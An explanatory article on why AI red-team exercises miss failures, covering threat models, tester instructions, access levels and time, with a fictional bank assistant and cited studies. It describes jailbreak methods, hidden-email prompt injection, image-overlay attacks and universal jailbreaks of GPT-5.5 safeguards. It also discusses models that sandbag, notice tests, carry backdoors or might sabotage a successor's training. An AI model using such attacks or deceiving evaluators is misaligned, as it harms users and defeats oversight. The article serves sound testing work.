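# The limits of red-team coverage: threat model, access, tools, expertise, languages and time

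## What a red-team exercise covers

A red-team exercise is a bounded effort in which people or programs attack an artificial intelligence (AI) system to find its failures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The testers often work with the system's developers in a controlled setting. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2025 that testers may receive a list of things the model should not do, then prompt it repeatedly to get it to do them, changing strategy as they go.

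The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a Prussian army tabletop game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and to Cold War simulations by the RAND Corporation, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to assess the security of classified systems, and AI developers later borrowed the term from computer security.

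A benchmark sends every model the same predetermined prompts and scores the answers, usually by machine. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British online-safety regulator Ofcom, contrasts this with red teaming, where testers write prompts for one particular model and change them as results come in. If requests that open with "tell me a story about" start to produce harmful answers, the testers can spend the rest of their time on stories. However, two red-team exercises are hard to compare because their attacks differ.

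Ordinary use differs from both because there are many customers, they have their own purposes, and most of them are not trying to break anything. Ofcom reports that OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each before release. That is at most 2,000 hours of testing, which 2,000 customers would match by using the product for an hour each.

### A bank assistant and the vocabulary

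A fictional example illustrates the terms. A bank plans to launch an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads customers' email to find bills, can move money out of their accounts, and works in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. Before launch, the bank hires a red team for two weeks.

- The *target system* is the exact model version, safeguards, instructions and connected tools under attack. The assistant with its mailbox and payment functions is one target system. The same model in a bare chat window is another.
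- A *failure* is an output or action that the exercise's own criteria count as harmful or forbidden, for example a payment the customer never asked for.
- A *threat model* states who might cause harm, by what means, to whom, and what counts as success. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, put it as a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" At the bank, one answer is a thief who emails a customer a false invoice and succeeds if the assistant pays it.
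- A *safeguard* is anything meant to prevent failures, such as refusal training, filters on input and output, or account bans. The bank might add a rule that the customer must confirm any payment above $500.
- A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A customer might ask the assistant to play a film character who explains money laundering.
- A *universal jailbreak* is one jailbreak method that works across a whole set of forbidden requests. The film character would qualify if the same trick unlocked everything on the bank's forbidden list.
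- *Indirect prompt injection* is an attack hidden in material that an AI agent (a model that can take actions) reads. White text at the foot of an email could instruct the assistant to forward the customer's statements to a stranger.
- *Automated red teaming* is the use of programs or AI models to generate, refine and send attacks. A second language model could rewrite the false invoice a thousand times overnight.
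- A *judge* is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, for example a bank employee who reads the Spanish transcripts.
- The *attack success rate* is successful attacks divided by attempts, under a stated way of counting both. Say the team makes ten attempts at each of 20 forbidden requests and succeeds six times, on five different requests. The rate is 3% of attempts, or 25% of requests.
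- A *null result* is an exercise, or part of one, that found no failure of the kind sought: two weeks of false invoices and no wrongful payment.

CSET notes that most exercises test a model in isolation, although many of the harms people worry about arise only when the model exchanges data with other services. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a position paper on what AI testers can learn from computer security, recommends that AI red teams examine the parts of a system that are not AI, such as the payment software at the bank.

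### Three senses of coverage

Coverage is the share of possible failures that an exercise found or could have found. Calculating that share requires knowing the full set of possible failures. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's entire "harm surface", but nobody has a list of everything on that surface. People who discuss coverage therefore mean coverage of some narrower set of failures, and they don't always mean the same set.

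Category coverage takes a list of kinds of harm (fraud, hate, privacy and so on) and asks how many of them the testers tried. It is the easiest kind of coverage to report and can take very little work, since a single prompt is enough to count a category as tried. It also depends on who wrote the list. Kennedy and colleagues discuss the complaints that in-house teams favour the developer's own classification over the one users would give, and that the popular lists are too general for any particular deployment. A general list will have an entry for fraud but probably not for wrong advice about overdraft fees in Vietnamese. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and concluded that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery", because the instructions to testers already limit which harms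 can surface.

Method coverage is how many ways of attacking the model the testers tried. Ofcom lists several, among them role play, telling the model to begin its answer by agreeing, and burying the request in irrelevant text. Models that withstand such techniques one at a time often fail against a combination. New techniques also keep appearing, so no list stays complete. Many-shot jailbreaking, which was new when Ofcom wrote, puts a long invented dialogue before the real request, in which an assistant answers harmful questions.

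Red-team coverage can be shown as a grid of vulnerability categories and attack methods. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a testing tool that reports an attack success rate for each combination of vulnerability and attack. The tool also saves the original prompt, the altered version, the answer and the judge's verdict for every attempt, so a reader with the records can see which combinations were not tested.

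Coverage of use is the share of failures in real use that the exercise covers. Many of these failures involve no attack. Ofcom's example is a Google search feature that told users that eating rocks can be healthy. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). They argue that red teaming inherited its focus on hostile attackers from security, and that this focus leads teams to neglect harms such as stereotyping or the poor treatment of dialects. In their view, current practice tends to reflect "narrow slices of AI risk": those that are measurable, that regulators ask about, or that have made headlines.

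Coverage of use can't be calculated before launch, because the failures it is measured against haven't happened yet. After launch, those failures are only partly known, because customers don't notice or report everything. Statistical methods can estimate some of the rest, under certain assumptions. A full grid is no substitute for this count, because it may include failures that rarely occur in use, such as one that takes twenty turns of patient manipulation, and still omit a mistake that the assistant makes with customers every morning.

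### Full marks on categories, almost none on methods

Suppose the bank's testers write a hundred plain requests for each of the twelve harm categories on a list, all in English and all typed into the chat window. They can truthfully report that they covered all twelve categories, even though they tried only one of the methods a thief might use, asking directly.

Testing every hazard category can still miss many failures if the test uses only one attack method. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 language models for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes industry benchmarks. This was a benchmark, not a red-team exercise, but it shows the effect of the attack method because the requests and the judge stayed the same. They first sent 1,200 plain requests in 12 hazard categories, then rewrote the same requests using publicly known jailbreaks and sent them again.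 The average share of acceptable answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. The share of unacceptable answers therefore roughly doubled, from 20% to 40%, although both runs covered all 12 categories.

Examining the categories more closely would not have revealed the problem. In eleven of the twelve, the drop was within six points of the average. Hate, which looked safest on plain requests, fell furthest, from 88.90% to 63.19%. The methods differed greatly in their effect. Two caused much of the drop, while the weakest had almost no effect. Goel and colleagues conclude that results "depend critically on the choice of tactics".

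The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Goel and colleagues checked their judge on 921 items with known answers, altered by the same attack techniques. It passed 17.1% of the unacceptable answers and flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 29.7% of any set of answers, but it flagged only about 20% in the plain run. Its error rates must therefore have been different on plain requests, and some of the twenty-point gap may come from the judge's errors rather than the models' behavior. All the models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and the test used single messages in English.

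A comparison by Cisco, which sells security products, supports the same conclusion. Its report *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation, for 15 models. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both models have since had successors. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, but conversations weren't always more effective. Against Amazon's Nova Lite, their success rate was 34.74 points lower than that of single messages. A tester who has tried only one of the two methods therefore can't correct for the other by adding a safety margin.

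### Unreachable failures and unfound failures

According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but it cannot guarantee that none does. An exercise that finds nothing may have missed a failure in either of two ways, which call for different remedies. A failure is *unreachable* if nothing the team was able or allowed to do could have exposed it. It is *unfound* if the team could have exposed it but its attempts did not.

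Threat model, access, tools, expertise and languages determine which failures a red team can find. At the bank, a threat model that covers only dishonest customers leaves out the thief who writes to an honest one. If the testers have access only to a chat window with no mailbox attached, they cannot try attacks hidden in emails. Some attacks require thousands of slightly altered messages, which a team cannot send without the right tools. A tester who has never seen invoice fraud is unlikely to think of changing one digit in a supplier's account number. A team in which nobody reads Vietnamese cannot tell whether a Vietnamese answer is harmful.

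Time decides how many of the reachable failures the team finds. A simple model shows the difference. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of exposing a certain failure, independently of the other attempts. After *n* attempts, the chance of having seen the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of triggering a failure, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of triggering it at least once, and five hundred have a 99% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since testers learn from each one. But if the failure requires something the test environment lacks, such as a mailbox, the chance is zero however many attempts the testers make.

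The time needed to break a safeguard varies widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute took about five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse, but ten minutes to break safeguards against some other harmful content. They broke the safeguards of every system they tested. The engagements that Feffer and colleagues reviewed ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. A thirty-minute exercise on a system with these safeguards would probably have found the ten-minute failure but missed the biological one, which a longer exercise could have found.

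More hours or more testers can turn up failures that a red-team exercise could have found but missed. Failures the exercise could not reach stay hidden until someone changes its design, for instance by connecting a mailbox or hiring a Vietnamese speaker. A null result is easier to interpret when it is reported with the limits of the search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, reports that testers tried to jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. That result leaves open what an attacker with more money would find, and what untested kinds of attack would find on any budget.

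Some limits fall on both sides of this division. Tools extend what a team can reach and also let it make more attempts per hour. Expertise is the clearest example. A fraud specialist on the bank's team makes the altered account number reachable, and she also knows which of the ordinary attacks to try first. In the formula, she lifts some values of *p* above zero and raises others. If she raises one from 1% to 5%, a hundred attempts find that failure more than 99% of the time instead of 63%.

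## Threat model and instructions

The bank's red team has to decide what to look for before it sends any messages. It records that decision in the threat model and gives it to the testers as instructions. According to CSET, the threat model determines which tests are "fair game" and what makes an output harmful in the given context. An exercise can therefore miss a failure because nobody tries what would cause it, or because a tester causes it and the team doesn't count it.

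### What each part leaves out

A threat model has five parts: the attacker, the means, the target, the victim and the criterion of success.

The person who triggers a failure need not be hostile. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme that Microsoft's AI red team uses, which has an "actor" instead of an attacker because that person may be a scammer or a typical user. If the bank's threat model lists only thieves, no tester will play the customer who asks whether the rent has been paid and finds that the assistant has paid it again.

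The means are what the actor knows, can do and can afford. In one Microsoft exercise, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over an image. Under a threat model that allowed only typed messages, the testers would have seen mostly refusals. Teams can safely leave out some means. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is a waste of effort to send instructions in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, to small models that can't read it.

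Some attacks work only against the whole product, not the model alone. In another Microsoft operation, the testers first got a system to reveal its internal functions. They then used a hidden instruction to make it write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Testers with access only to the underlying model would not have had those functions to call or any user data to extract.

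A product can harm people who never use it. CSET gives the example of a malicious user who uses an image editor to make intimate pictures of people without their consent. A red team that looks only for harm to users would miss the harm to the people in the pictures.

The criterion of success determines how borderline cases are counted. Suppose the bank's assistant fills in the thief's payment and then asks the customer to confirm it. The attack failed if success means that money left the account, but it worked if success means that the assistant obeyed the thief. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that only a threat model can define. Two teams with different criteria are then measuring different things, even if their percentages are similar. Writing the criterion down helps, but doesn't remove all doubt. In *STAR*, a red-team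 study from Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) asked raters whether each conversation broke a particular rule, and the raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start with a possible harm and work back to the ways of causing it. A team that starts with its favourite attack may learn little about the system it is testing.

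### An email assistant and a legal chatbot

CSET describes two threat models from real exercises on language models. The table arranges them by the five parts.

| Part | Company assistant | Legal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who knows something about the system and wants private data | An ordinary user, perhaps with no legal background |
| Means | Instructions hidden in an email | Questions in a chat window |
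| Target | A model that can read and send email and see company data | A model with some knowledge of law |
| Victim | The company whose finances, customers or plans become public | The user who acts on the advice and may face a fine or court sanctions |
| Criterion of success | The assistant sends private data to the attacker | The chatbot gives false legal information or advice |

If a team spends two weeks on the assistant and never gets it to leak a file, the team has learned almost nothing about the chatbot, which has no mailbox and so can't be attacked the same way. A judge who checks answers for leaked files would also pass a polite, well-written answer that gives the wrong filing deadline. Likewise, a hundred sound answers about tenancy law don't show what the assistant will do with a malicious email.

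The remedies differ too. CSET suggests that the assistant should ignore malicious prompts in emails and alert support staff, and that the chatbot should either refuse to give legal advice or point users to reputable sources. Refusing every legal question would not stop the assistant from leaking the accounts. Some evidence carries over if both products run on the same model, because a jailbreak that works on one is worth trying on the other, but it still has to lead to the harm in question.

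One system can need several threat models. In discussing testing software, which has a built-in threat model, CSET notes that testing whether an AI assistant can be tricked into emailing out secrets doesn't cover the risk that it destroys digital infrastructure on its own. The assistant could do that while working for a user with no bad intentions.

### Realistic attackers or open exploration

Researchers disagree about how closely a threat model should follow real attackers. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams often don't base their tests on one. Red teams in computer security write down a particular attacker's goals, resources and techniques, and then imitate that attacker. They say AI red teams tend to focus on the model alone, ignore easier routes to the same harm, or speculate about threats without checking them against reports of real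 attacks. In jailbreak research, one of their examples, a tester may work hard to extract text that anyone could find with a web search, or raise an attack success rate by a few points without changing what an attacker could do with the result.

They recommend that teams build profiles of likely attackers from reports of real attacks and from the system's own records, and update those profiles often. Teams should then focus on weaknesses that would do great harm and that someone is likely to exploit.

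Their evidence includes a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or preparation before the engagement. The security papers covered more of the stages, but none reported an attack on an AI component. This evidence is weakened by the possibility that the gap reflects what people write up rather than how company red teams work, since researchers who publish a new jailbreak have little reason to describe planning meetings with a client. Still, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) makes a similar complaint, describing most efforts as focusing on jailbreaks, with limited threat modelling.

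Red teams have reason to explore openly because reports of real attacks cover only what people have already noticed. A new ability can create a harm that no report or list includes. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of models that may be more persuasive than earlier chatbots. To explore how a scammer might use one, their team assured a model that nobody would be harmed, told it about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech software so that it could run a scam by voice. Majumdar and colleagues want teams to explore hypotheticals even more widely, including the incentives and organisations around a system, and they object to treating red teaming as a contest to break things.

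Sinha and colleagues discuss a related objection, that methods from computer security would impose the wrong structure on AI testing while the technology is changing fast. They reply that attackers use whatever method is easiest, whether it exploits AI or ordinary software. That is a good answer for thieves, but it helps less when a customer receives bad advice about an overdraft, because there is no attacker.

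The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models, especially for researchers, provided that the models are comprehensive and that teams follow them accurately. A team can imagine a new threat and still describe it exactly. Microsoft's scam exercise was speculative, but it had a named actor, a procedure and a victim who could lose money. The disagreement over how much freedom to give testers is harder to resolve.

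### Narrow and open instructions

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six public exercises and found that broad goals, such as uncovering "harmful" behavior, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped broad goals would lead testers to try many different things. But some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that take longer to elicit may go untested.

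Narrow instructions can limit what a red team discusses. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, a tester in industry describes receiving a list of keywords. The team kept its discussions within the list and had no broader goal to discuss.

Weidinger and colleagues looked for a way to steer testers without losing breadth. Their 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. For each conversation, a program randomly assembled instructions on which rule to break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group. The testers chose the topic themselves.

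The researchers then sorted a sample of these conversations into 20 groups by subject. They added real conversations that users had flagged as bad, and conversations from two exercises with more open instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker convention DEF CON. They concluded that the more open instructions had not given broader coverage.

Their counts support this only in part. The three largest groups held 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so by this simple measure DEF CON, an open exercise, was the least concentrated. The clearer result is that testers focused on the topics they were told to test. The two groups on gender bias and racism, which STAR had targeted, made up 42% of its conversations, compared with 6% of Anthropic's and 3% of DEF CON's.

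All three exercises missed much of what users complained about. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but no more than 1.3% of any red team's. Software and image analysis made up 13% of the flagged conversations and at most 0.3% of any red team's. Part of the reason is that the STAR testers couldn't upload files.

This comparison was not a controlled experiment, since the exercises had different testers and different models. The models' writing styles may also have affected the grouping. The comparison does not show whether experts would do well under such narrow instructions. Weidinger and colleagues suspect that experts would find it harder to use their knowledge, and suggest giving them the instructions as starting points.

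### An experiment on instructions

In a 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that changed only the instructions, using AI models in place of human testers. They had first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 were automated.

They identified thirteen ways the instructions differed. Four concern the text itself: how specifically it names a domain, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The others are the expertise required, the target and how testers reach it, the rules of conduct, the tester's role, the method of evaluation, the format of the findings, limits on time and other resources, whether testers work at the same time, and the incentives.

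Instructions varied widely in specificity and length. In one exercise, people were told to "make the AI behave badly", while other instructions named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Some were one line long and others ran to more than 500 words. Instructions for people often included prohibitions, while AI attackers were often told to disregard ethical limits.

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five exercises with human testers. These came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 instruction sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the most specific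 version added instructions for making the poison ricin.

An attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each set. An automated method then refined the prompts and sent them to five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Some responses were unusable, which left 20,812 for analysis. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

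| Feature of the instructions | Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| How specifically they named the risk | Broad | 0.183 |
| | Middle | 0.161 |
| | Specific | 0.173 |
| Examples | With | 0.217 |
| | Without | 0.144 |
| Definitions of harm | With | 0.151 |
| | Without | 0.187 |
| Length | Short | 0.180 |
| | Medium | 0.149 |
| | Long | 0.192 |

Broad and specific instructions both had higher overall success rates in the table than those in the middle, but the rise at the specific end came entirely from psychological harm, where the rate went from 16.0% to 22.7%. For the other two harms, success fell at each step toward more detail. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad instructions and about 5% of the time with either of the others. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers refusals,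 while broader requests avoid them. They also suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition may trigger a refusal. They did not test these explanations directly.

They then compared the influence of the instructions with that of the target model, using the odds of success, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A typical shift (one standard deviation) in the kind of harm multiplied the odds by about 1.24, and a typical shift in the target model multiplied them by about 1.31. These shifts would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues infer that what an exercise looks for matters nearly as much as which model it tests, and that coverage is therefore largely a design decision.

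### Testing the conclusion

Part of that conclusion is clear without an experiment, because testers told to look for copyright violations are unlikely to report payment fraud. The experiment is relevant to the further claim that the wording and focus of instructions have a large effect on what an exercise finds, but the evidence for that claim is mixed.

The experiment's main limitation is that it measured success rates and did not count distinct harms. Each instruction set produced 500 attacks, so a success rate of 18% would mean 90 successes, which could be 90 versions of the same story or 90 different problems. An instruction could raise the success rate but narrow the coverage by leading the attacker to repeat whatever works. Feffer and colleagues call the rate a heuristic and print a few paired examples in which different instructions led to different attacks. The subject counts in STAR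 are more direct evidence of coverage, although they lack a controlled comparison.

The rate also counts answers of very different severity equally. One response that counted as a success completed a branding form for an imaginary energy drink, giving its name as Red Bull and describing a logo with two red bulls. Another described in technical detail how to extract ricin.

How much the kind of harm matters relative to the target model depends heavily on which models are in the set. Feffer and colleagues repeated the analysis with a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target. The effects of the instructions kept the same direction, but the variance between target models, on the logarithmic scale of the analysis, rose from 0.074 to 3.035. A typical shift in the target model now multiplied or divided the odds by about 5.7. Dividing the odds by 5.7 lowers the earlier 17% success rate to about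 3.5%. The kind of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the model only among the five open-weight models, which had fairly similar defenses. For the frontier model alone, instruction length had no statistically significant effect.

The results for examples and definitions are observational because the researchers compared the five source texts as they stood, without adding or removing either. Only the texts from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had examples, and only those from Meta and the UK institute defined harm. Meta's text also included instructions to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep messages to 30 words, so its definitions may not have caused its lower success rate.

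In a second run, with a frontier model as the attacker, the effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant in the main test. They became significant again when the researchers removed the term that allowed for other differences between the five texts. The researchers had a technical reason to remove it, because five texts are too few to separate those differences from the effects of examples and definitions. But without that term, the researchers can't rule out that something else in the texts produced the result.

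Comparisons between levels of detail are more reliable because the researchers assigned the levels, but the subject changed along with the level. The middle level for harm to autonomy was loss of intellectual property, and for psychological harm it was self-harm. A difference between levels may therefore show that models' safeguards are stronger on some subjects than others, regardless of how precise the request is. Testing several subjects at each level would help separate the effect of subject from the effect of detail.

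Finally, the attackers were programs following instructions written for people, and they sometimes misinterpreted them. Given instructions about harm to autonomy, the attacking model produced the opening prompt "Can you explain the concept of climate change?" Given instructions about intellectual property, it asked for a coffee shop logo. The automated method refined such prompts before the final attack, but a low success rate may still partly reflect misinterpreted instructions. A human tester would probably have understood what was intended, though people also depart from instructions, for example by returning to whatever is easiest. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations do not replace research with human participants.

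The effect is modest. The four features in the table together explained about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded, and adding the kind of harm, the source text and the target model raised this to about 10%. Much of the rest is chance variation in single attacks. An effect of that size can still change a finding. If the bank's testers find little harmful financial advice, the wording of their instructions is one possible reason. An easy way to check is to rewrite the instructions and run the test again. Keeping both versions with the results would let later readers see what the testers had set out to find.

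## Access to the system

The bank's red team can attack only what the bank gives it. The bank has to decide which version of the assistant to hand over, which parts to include (the filters, for example, or the mailbox), and how much of its internal workings the testers may inspect. These decisions determine which failures the team can find and affect whether its findings will hold for the assistant that customers eventually use.

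### Which version

OpenAI's outside testers may receive anything from an early snapshot to the finished product. Ahmad and colleagues compare four types of access.

| What testers get | What they can learn | Why the results may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A model before release, without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do | It is harder to use, may not show its full abilities, and lacks the safeguards of the released product |
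| A model before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses, and what later training has added to its abilities | The released product will have more safeguards |
| A model before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether some of the outer safeguards work, such as filters | It may still lack policy enforcement and the detection of misuse |
| The released product | How all the safeguards and connected tools work together | The results do apply, but users already have the product |

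Giving red-teamers early access to a model shows its developer what the model might do if its safeguards failed, while there is still time to act. But later training can remove a failure or add a new ability, so both good and bad early results can become outdated.

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation two versions of the model, one close to the launch version and one that refused less often. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's own account of the testing, the US center's cyber specialists used the less restricted version when the launch version refused. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two early versions with the content filters off. On one set of tasks, the model still refused so often that SecureBio could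 draw only limited conclusions. Those versions also differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to repeat its tests.

Test results can also depend on the model's settings. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with more parallel computation on each request. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as applying to both. However, on a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%.

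Testing only the final version of a model can be too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues this about models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Companies use new models internally, often long before release, and such a model could sabotage the training of its successor during that time. An outside team that arrives shortly before launch can't prevent that.

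### Which parts

An AI product usually has several layers of safeguards, and testers who receive only the model can test only one of them. GPT-5.5, for example, is trained to refuse cyber misuse. A fast program also picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a second AI model, which blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can also review, restrict or ban accounts, and it reserves some abilities for users whose identity it has verified.

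An attack can succeed against the model but fail against the product. In OpenAI's tests of its biological safeguards, persistent experts got GPT-5.5 itself to fail. A separate classifier caught the serious cases, and OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak it had verified. Testing only the model would have overstated what a user could obtain, and the product's results alone would have hidden how much depended on the classifier.

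For the same reason, a model's failure rates don't apply directly to the product. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns might break its harassment policy if the model's own training is the only safeguard counted. It expects the rate in actual use to be lower.

Testing without account enforcement makes a system look weaker than it is. A tester whose account is exempt from bans can send thousands of suspicious messages, while a thief might lose his account after ten. But a thief can open new accounts, so the bank can't assume that a ban would have stopped him. Testing without tools usually makes a system look stronger than it is, because it removes whole routes of attack, as with the missing mailbox.

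Testers can learn more if they can also switch off layers of protection one at a time. For a test of its biological safeguards, OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute disable selected protections, try prototypes, and read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Testers with this access can look for a weakness in one layer without also having to get past the others. They still have to combine the weaknesses into one attack to show that the product fails.

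### The GPT-5.5 safeguard test

The UK AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before launch. OpenAI reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

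The six-hour result therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed, and the jailbreak may or may not work on the released product. OpenAI has some evidence that the changes helped. It ran separate campaigns with outside experts, and the launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from them. But OpenAI already knew about those attacks, and a safeguard that blocks all known attacks can still fail against a variation nobody has tried. To look for such a variation, the institute would have needed a working copy of the final system and time to attack it again.

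### How deeply testers can look

A language model consists of billions of numbers called *weights*, which are set by training. When the model processes a message, it computes further numbers called *activations*. A *gradient* measures how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

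- *Black-box access* lets testers send inputs and read outputs. They can use test questions, handwritten jailbreaks, and attacks developed on other models.
- *Grey-box access* adds limited internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word. An attack program can use those probabilities to tell which failed attempts came close.
- *White-box access* adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Testers can calculate which change to a prompt will have the most effect, look for signs of what the model knows, or retrain it to bring out abilities that its developer tried to suppress.
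- *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how the developer built and tested the system, including training data, source code and internal results. Testers can use it to trace a failure to its cause and to concentrate on what the developer's own tests left out.

These kinds of access don't replace one another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior. Even testers with the complete training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor from outputs alone.

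Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Charnock and colleagues class access to this reasoning as black-box because it is text, although developers often don't show it in full to ordinary users. Seeing the reasoning can change how testers interpret a result. To check whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, Apollo Research gave it an incentive to score below 50% on a test. It scored 99.6%, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that this was a test of its alignment, and sometimes named the kind of test. The model might behave differently when it sees no sign of a test.

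A model might also recognize a test without writing that down. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason. This access lets them change the model's activations to try to suppress its awareness of the test, then see whether its behavior changes.

Testers with more access than users may find failures that users cannot trigger. For example, altering a model's activations can produce a harmful answer that no typed message would, and customers using a bank's chatbot can only type messages. Retraining a model on harmful examples shows what someone could do after stealing the weights, or through a service that lets customers train the model, but it reveals little about what a thief could do through the bank's chat window. Testers should report the access that each such finding required.

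### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and if they find no problems, it may be because they guessed wrong.

White-box methods also find different failures. A program can use gradients to construct a prompt that looks like gibberish to people but defeats a model's safeguards, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of it. Researchers developed some of the strongest attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using models with public weights, and then tried them on the closed models. This example also weakens the case for white-box access, since it shows that testers with black-box access can borrow white-box attacks.

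Casper and colleagues also think that looking inside a model could support stronger claims of safety. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, she can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but only on the questions she thinks to ask. White-box access also lets her train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though this wouldn't be proof, because a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

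The case for outside-the-box access is simpler. For instance, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child sexual abuse material that others had overlooked. Testing a model's answers would not have been a practical way to find it.

Others put more value on black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, an advantage over experiments on activations. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. OpenAI's position, set out by Ahmad and colleagues, is more moderate. They consider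 their four types of access effective for assessing the risks of deployment, and think deeper access might help with other work, such as research on models' inner workings.

Developers' main concern about deeper access is leaks. Charnock and colleagues explain that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry trade secrets from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, which a company may not have just before a launch.

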